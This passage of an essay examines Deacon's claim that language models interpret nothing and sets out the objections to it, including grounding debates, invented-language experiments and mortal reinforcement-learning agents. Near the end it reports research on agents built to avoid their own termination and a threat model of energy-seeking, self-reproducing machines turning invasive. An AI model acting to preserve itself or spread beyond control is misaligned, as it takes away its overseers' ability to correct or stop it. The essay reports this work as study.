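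The second feature is decompression. A cell decompresses its genes by using them to build proteins, and Pourdavood said in his 2024 talk that people decompress a model by interpreting it creatively. The match is loose, because a computer must first turn the model's stored numbers into readable text, and it does this without anyone's interpretation. This step most closely resembles the copying of DNA into RNA, which happens before the cell uses the result. In this comparison, the text corresponds to the RNA and the person reading it to the rest of the cell.

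Externalization, the third feature, means that a pattern persists outside the activity that produced it. The nucleotide chain in Deacon's most complex autogen is an earlier example. Pourdavood and colleagues call the patterns in a model "fossils" of meaningful activity, which keep relations between symbols but have lost the living contexts those relations came from. For example, a model retains the pattern that people write "smoke" near "fire" and "cough", but not the experience of coughing in smoke that helped produce it.

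The fourth feature is recursion. People read what a model produces, some of it changes what they think and write, and their writing can go into the training of later models. *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (2026) describes people and models as a mixed population of language users and warns that models trained on their own output may lose quality and complexity. This is a practical reason to keep people involved, but it concerns the quality of the text, not whether the text means anything to the model.

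The comparison with DNA works best for the order of events, because human culture existed before language models, just as self-maintaining chemistry existed before DNA in Deacon's account of the origin of life. It is weaker on dependence, because cells now die without working DNA, while a culture that lost its language models would carry on.

Pourdavood and colleagues conclude that models matter as tools for "cultural evolvability", a culture's capacity to produce new variations worth keeping. They recommend using models for self-reflection and for playfully generating hypotheses in a low-stakes simulated setting. People would then judge the results by their own norms and tastes.

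The emphasis on play matches the book Deacon is now writing, which argues that complexity often arises when selection pressure on living things eases. His example on the podcast was haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. It began as a duplicate of myoglobin, which holds oxygen in muscle. The spare copy was free to vary, and some of the variants turned out to work well together. Machine-written text could give a culture the same kind of spare material, provided that someone sorts through it. This suits a writer who asks a chatbot for twenty plots and keeps one, but it suits a model that runs software or moves money much less well, because that model's mistakes have effects before anyone has interpreted them.

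### The argument in steps

Deacon has not published his case against language models as a list of premises. The reconstruction below separates two claims that he tends to make together. The first is that a model's tokens lack the icons and indices that lie beneath symbols:

1. A word refers to things in the world only because iconic and indexical interpretations support it. This is Deacon's own claim, in the New York abstract and in his earlier work.
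2. A model that learns from text has only the relations between tokens to learn from. This premise is a reconstruction from how such models work.
3. Those relations do not supply the icons and indices that people relied on when they learned the words. This is also a reconstruction, though the remark about fossils without their living contexts comes close to it.
4. So the tokens do not refer to anything in the world for the model. This conclusion is a reconstruction too, and the nearest Deacon comes to it is his statement that AI is "not grounded".

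The second claim is that the model is not an interpreter, because nothing is at stake for it:

5. Only a system that maintains itself, and so has something at stake, can interpret a sign. This is Deacon's own claim.
6. A language model does not maintain itself, so nothing is at stake for it. Deacon has said that AI contains no value. The reason given here extends his 2011 remark about computations to language models.
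7. So the model interprets nothing. This step is a reconstruction, but Faggella reports Deacon as saying that models are not "meaning-making systems".
8. A sign vehicle refers to something only for an interpreter. This is the starting point of Deacon's theory.
9. So a model's output has meaning only for the people who read it. Pourdavood, Jacob and Deacon come close to stating this when they write that the patterns in a model become meaningful only through human reinterpretation.

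The first claim is weaker than the conclusion Deacon wants. Even if steps 1 to 4 are right, a model might interpret one token as an index of another, much as the chimpanzees Sherman and Austin at first did with "pour" and "Coke". It would then be a simple kind of interpreter with no access to the world its words describe. Deacon's dog has the opposite limitation, because it connects the word "walk" with an actual walk but not with the word "stroll".

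The second claim does not depend on the first. If a model interprets nothing, it has no icons or indices, whatever data it learned from. The two claims also call for different remedies. Connecting a model to cameras and a robot arm might supply some of the missing indices, but it would not give the model anything to lose. An autogen, if someone made one, would satisfy step 5 but could not use words. The conclusion in step 9 therefore depends on step 5, for which Deacon has not given a complete argument.

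### Why readers sense a speaker

People who accept that a chatbot has no mind often keep treating it as if it had one. In *The Embodied Hijack* (2026), Sheila Macrine, an education researcher at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, offers an explanation that resembles Deacon's view of living things. Macrine argues that throughout human evolution, fluent communication and replies that fitted what someone had just said came only from living bodies, which maintained themselves, could be harmed and persisted through time, so the human brain learned to treat fluent replies as evidence of such a being. Language models produce the same signals with no such being behind them.

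Macrine thinks the usual explanation, that people naively attribute minds to objects, accounts for their immediate reaction to chatbots but not for its persistence in people who know better. In Deacon's example of the mirror, an adult who learns how it works no longer takes the reflection for another person. Macrine hypothesizes that learning how a chatbot works does not have the same effect. She therefore recommends changing the design of chatbots and puts less hope in educating their users.

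The hypothesis predicts that people's tendency to treat a system as a person depends on the signals it gives, such as its fluency and responsiveness, and not on what they believe about it. Researchers could test this by varying a chatbot's fluency while telling some users that a person was typing and others that a machine was. If the users' beliefs made a large difference, that would count against the hypothesis. In the 1960s people confided in ELIZA, a simple program that mostly turned their statements back into questions, which suggests that great fluency is unnecessary.

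Macrine assumes, without trying to prove it, that current models have no mind. If she is right about the brain, people would sense a speaker behind fluent text whether or not there was one, so the strength of that impression is not evidence for or against Deacon's view.

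## How well does the argument stand up to objections?

Some objections to Deacon's case weaken only his claim that a model's tokens lack icons and indices, while others challenge his claim that a model interprets nothing. He has answered few of them directly, so most of his possible replies must be inferred from his theory.

### Links to the world through other people's words

Stevan Harnad illustrated the grounding problem with someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads to more Chinese. A language model seems to be in the same position, but Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that some of its internal states refer to things in the world, whether or not anyone reads the output. They do not claim that models understand anything.

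They draw two requirements from philosophical theories of representation. First, a state must carry information about something through some chain of causes, and the system must use that information. Second, carrying that information must be the state's function in Millikan's historical sense, which means that evolution, learning or training preserved the state because it carried the information. For example, edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex sometimes respond when there is no edge, and this counts as a mistake because evolution selected them for responding to real edges.

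Models meet the causal requirement indirectly, because people see fires and write about them, and the writing shapes the model. The functional requirement is harder to meet, because next-token predictions are scored only against text. But developers also train chatbots on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. When the judges prefer the truer answer, training strengthens the internal states that helped produce it, and whether an answer is true depends on the world.

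Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more cautiously that prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains. Their best case is Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained on move lists from the board game Othello without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Nanda and colleagues found internal states that corresponded to whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they altered the state for one square, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. But Othello has fixed rules and very few kinds of object, so the result may not apply to ordinary conversation.

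Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) reply in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that any such tracking is borrowed from people who had already connected their words to things. They compare two ways of getting from a question to a claim about the world. In the first, a person reads and interprets a text, and can also go and look at the world. In the second, a person writes a prompt, the model calculates an output, and the person interprets it. The model has no equivalent of going and looking. Because it works on text that people have already grounded, it avoids the grounding problem without solving it.

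Coelho Mollo and Millière had anticipated this. They say that a model's states came to refer through people, but that it does not follow that the states refer only when people interpret them. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they learned the word from others and still refer to uranium when they use it. The two-route diagram does not refute this, because Floridi and colleagues drew it on the assumption that the user does the interpreting.

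The comparison with uranium has a weakness. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), his response to Floridi and colleagues, Harnad argues that words learned from other words rest on words learned by sensing and handling things. Someone who has never encountered uranium has still lifted heavy objects and touched metal, but a model trained only on text has learned no words this way. In a later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that this complete dependence on people makes such models substantially different from living things. It is less clear how much direct contact a speaker needs, since people blind from birth use colour words competently.

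Deacon has partly replied to this objection. He and his co-authors described the patterns in a model as fossils, granting that the patterns came from contact with the world but denying that the contact survives in them. The rest of his reply has to be inferred, but he could say that the standard of truth in training belongs to the judges, as a refrigerator's target temperature belongs to its owner. On this view, if a chatbot gives a wrong answer about Paris, the person who asked is worse off, but nothing has gone wrong for the chatbot.

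Coelho Mollo and Millière would answer that a function needs only the right history. They accept the odd consequence that if an untrained model happened by chance to contain exactly the same numbers as a trained one, its states would refer to nothing, because no training had selected them. The two models would still produce the same answers. By contrast, Deacon's theory implies that the first autogen, which would have formed by chance and had no ancestors, would interpret from the start because of how it was organised. The two sides disagree about whether history or present organisation matters, and more facts about how developers train models will not settle that.

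### Images, code and invented languages

Many models now take in images, run the programs they write and act on the results. Suppose a model runs a faulty program it has written and gets an error message. That type of message regularly occurs with that type of fault, and the model uses it to decide which line to change. An index depends on this kind of correlation, as in Deacon's own example of a screenful of random letters.

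There is also evidence that models use what is in a picture. Floridi and colleagues describe an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a matching scene made a word easier for a model to predict than word co-occurrence alone would have made it. When the experimenters disabled some of the components that passed on information from the scene, the predictions got worse. The claim that models lack icons and indices depends on the premise that they can learn only from the relations between tokens, which is no longer true of these systems.

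Even on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, adding a camera does not automatically make a model refer to the world. They doubt that CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, refers to anything in the world, because its training rewarded only correct matching. SayCan joined a language model to a robot, but the language model never learned from whether the robot's actions succeeded. Newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, learn from images and movements together, so training can preserve internal states because those states help actions succeed.

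Floridi and colleagues object that photographs, sensor readings and search results are only more content for the model to process. That is fair for a captioned photograph, which a person took and described, but less convincing for a robot whose camera is pointing at a cup that nobody has described. They answer that even a robot only processes representations and lacks the experience that people have. But human eyes also turn light into nerve signals, so their argument depends mainly on the claim about experience, and they would need a theory of experience to support it.

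Deacon can concede that models are acquiring something like indices and still deny that anything interprets them. An error message is an index only for a system that interprets it, and correcting a program does nothing to keep the model in existence. Deacon has not made this reply himself, but it follows from his definition of an interpretant. He would have to give up much of his claim that models lack icons and indices, but he could keep his claim that they lack an interpreter.

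Experiments on what models can do raise a similar issue. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (September 2026), Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues tested the view that surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, explain everything a language model does. They described invented languages to models without giving examples, and chose rules whose correct results would look very unlike ordinary text. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen with and without written-out reasoning, and ran each of these fifty times on each task.

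One set of tasks checked whether models merely repeat odd letters they have just seen. The models wrote an ordinary English story, then an English story after a prompt that listed rare pairs of letters, and then a story in a language that the prompt said was built from those pairs. The researchers measured what share of the letter pairs in each story came from the rare list. These are the medians for the three models whose output they had cleaned of extra material:

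| Model | English story | English story, rare pairs in prompt | Story in the invented language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

Seeing the letters had a small effect, and being told to use them as a language had a very large one. Llama hardly used the letters even when told to, and its results in the last two conditions did not differ significantly.

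In another set, the models had to follow each verb with an irrelevant one ending in "-qw". Every model produced pairs that were less similar in meaning when the instructions stressed that the second verb should be unrelated to the first. The hardest tasks required translating between two invented systems. In one, the ending that marked the past in the first system marked the future in the second. Another required answers in digits and punctuation that shared no characters with the prompt. On that task, where 1 is a perfect match, the median score was 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen occasionally matched an answer key exactly. GPT-4o was more than two years old by then, so the low scores are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

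These results are strong evidence against the idea that models only reproduce familiar sequences of words. They might also seem to be evidence against Deacon's view, because he relied on similar performance when he wrote about the chimpanzees Sherman and Austin. If such performance is good evidence about chimpanzees, he needs a reason to reject it for models.

Deacon has a reason to treat the chimpanzees' test results differently from a language model's, though it is again an inference from his theory. The chimpanzees were alive, so on his view they were already interpreters, and the test only had to show how they were interpreting. With a model, the question is whether there is an interpreter at all, and a test can't settle that if a system with nothing at stake could in principle get every answer right. No test score can therefore count against his claim, but a model's failures can't support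 it either.

### Interpreters that are not living or not human

N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar, debated Deacon on 31 March 2023 in the closing session of the series Signs of Artificial Life (NYU Humanities, 2023). In her later essay *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)*, she largely agrees with him that only humans can sustain symbolic thought. But she defines cognition much more widely, as a process that interprets information in contexts that connect it with meaning. Her criteria are sensing, interpreting, responding flexibly, anticipating and learning. One of her examples is a tree frog whose embryos can hatch early when a snake attacks. She concludes that language models have cognitive capabilities and that their texts are more than projections of probability.

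Hayles's criteria nearly reverse Deacon's ordering. She excludes devices that work only by automatic feedback and says that a response without alternatives is not an interpretation. The plain autogen responds to every breach in the same way, so it would fail her test, while a model that can answer a question in many ways would do better. Yet Hayles also holds that an interpretation can be wrong, and in her account of organisms, survival usually decides what matters. Deacon could ask what decides what matters for a model. This question is inferred from his theory, but it is close to his remark to Sister Ilia Delio that AI contains no value except what people impose on it.

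Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, goes further than Hayles. In an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, he says language models are already generally intelligent. His book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) argues that intelligence is prediction, whatever material does the predicting, and that it extends continuously from the first self-copying molecules to modern AI. Like Deacon, he thinks the origin of life and the origin of intelligence are the same question.

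Agüera y Arcas's team made a "soup" of a few thousand short computer tapes, each holding 64 random bytes. The computer repeatedly picked two tapes, joined them and ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself. Programs that copied themselves eventually appeared. Deacon's objection to self-copying molecules, that copying counts as success only to an outside observer, applies equally to these programs. Agüera y Arcas also partly supports Deacon when he says that the point of having a brain is to act in ways that influence one's own future happiness and existence. A language model predicts, but its predictions do not serve to keep it in existence, so Agüera y Arcas has to hold that prediction is intelligence even without the purpose he gives for it in brains.

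Some followers of Peirce find interpretants in the machine. *The meaning of prompts and the prompts of meaning* (Thellefsen, Dewi and Sørensen, 2025) treats a model's response as the interpretant of the user's prompt. The philosopher Catherine Legg is more cautious in *Peirce and Generative AI*, a forthcoming chapter in a collection on pragmatism. She stresses that a sign gets its meaning from further public use. If someone names a new pink beetle, the name becomes a genuine sign only when other people start using it for similar beetles. Models learn words from records of such use, which Legg considers an advance on older programs that relied on hand-written definitions. But she thinks models do not yet interpret signs fully, because they lack robust indices to real objects and iconic structures, above all logical form, to constrain their associations.

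Legg therefore agrees with Deacon about what is missing, but engineers might fill the gaps she describes without building anything that maintains itself. She also describes Google's PageRank as deriving an interpretation. PageRank counts each link to a web page as a vote and gives more weight to votes from important pages. The resulting ranking is an interpretation of the links that none of the people who made them intended.

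A ranking at least reaches the person searching, but much of what models now write reaches nobody. For example, a model may write a command to delete a set of files, which another program runs at once without anyone seeing the text. If output has meaning only for the people who read it, the command has no meaning, even though it works only because it follows the conventions of a programming language.

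Deacon could say that having an effect is different from being a sign. A smoke detector can set off the sprinklers in an empty warehouse without anything there interpreting its signal. He has a better reply in his account of DNA, which is a sign within a system that maintains itself even though nobody reads it. By the same reasoning, the unread command could be a sign within the company whose records it changes, and deleting the wrong files would be a mistake by the company's standard. The 2025 paper's comparison between models and DNA suggests this reply, but applying it to unread commands is an inference. If Deacon accepted it, he would have to revise his conclusion to say that output has meaning within the living systems that use it, even when no human reads it.

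### Building a machine that maintains itself

The remaining objection is that, even if Deacon's condition is correct, artificial agents could be built to meet it. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) want researchers to develop artificial agents that can die. They work within reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns from the results of its actions. They call an agent vulnerable if events can damage its sensors, its means of acting or the policy by which it chooses actions, and mortal if it can enter a terminal state, which it cannot leave through any action of its own. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the programmer resets the agent after such a state, but a mortal agent is not reset.

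To avoid terminal states, the agent tries to keep its options open. Christov-Moore and colleagues measure this by "empowerment", the agent's capacity to influence the variety of its future states. In the simplest case, where every action has a certain result, an agent that can bring about n different results has an empowerment of

E = log₂ n

A robot that can reach four positions has 2 bits of empowerment. If damage leaves it able to reach only two, it has 1 bit. In a terminal state, all its actions have the same result, so its empowerment is zero. Because other agents can widen or narrow an agent's options, the researchers argue that mortal agents could come to protect others as well as themselves.

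Empowerment uses the same mathematics as Shannon's measure, so Deacon's objection to that measure also applies to empowerment. The formula counts the futures open to an agent, whether or not any of them is good for the agent. Christov-Moore and colleagues link empowerment to survival by arguing that agents with more options will generally last longer.

Whether such an agent would meet Deacon's condition or only imitate it depends on what maintains the agent. If the agent exists only in a simulation, its death changes some stored numbers, and the computer keeps running. Deacon's remark that a simulated solar system contains no gravity applies here. A physical robot that finds its own charger has more to lose, but a factory made its parts and its designers gave it the drive to persist. An autogen's repairs, by contrast, produce the catalysts and the shell that make further repairs possible.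 Christov-Moore and colleagues mention this capacity of living things to regenerate themselves, but an agent could meet their definition of mortality without making any part of itself.

A robot that rebuilt its own parts, including the parts that did the rebuilding, would be much harder to dismiss. Deacon would have to say how much of its own upkeep it must do, and the case of a patient who needs a ventilator to stay alive already makes that difficult.

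Deacon's theory seems to allow artificial interpreters in principle. He has said that chemists could make an autogen, and by his account an autogen interprets, even if it is made in a laboratory. His condition for interpretation also specifies a kind of organisation but no particular material, which brings him closer to Agüera y Arcas than their views of language models suggest. In Daniel Faggella's description of the interview on The Trajectory, Deacon contrasts living systems with "today's AI systems", which leaves open whether later systems could interpret. It is still an inference that he would accept a self-building robot as an interpreter.

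Others disagree about how likely such machines are and how they would behave. Jaeger (2023), a biologist who also starts from the way living things produce themselves, calls true agency in artificial systems "extremely unlikely". Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, thinks machines that seek energy and reproduce could become invasive well before they were superintelligent, and recommends engineering standards that forbid machines from harvesting energy directly from their surroundings. Christov-Moore and colleagues hope that a machine with its own survival at stake would learn to care for others. Deacon's condition does not support that hope, because an autogen meets the condition by repairing only itself.
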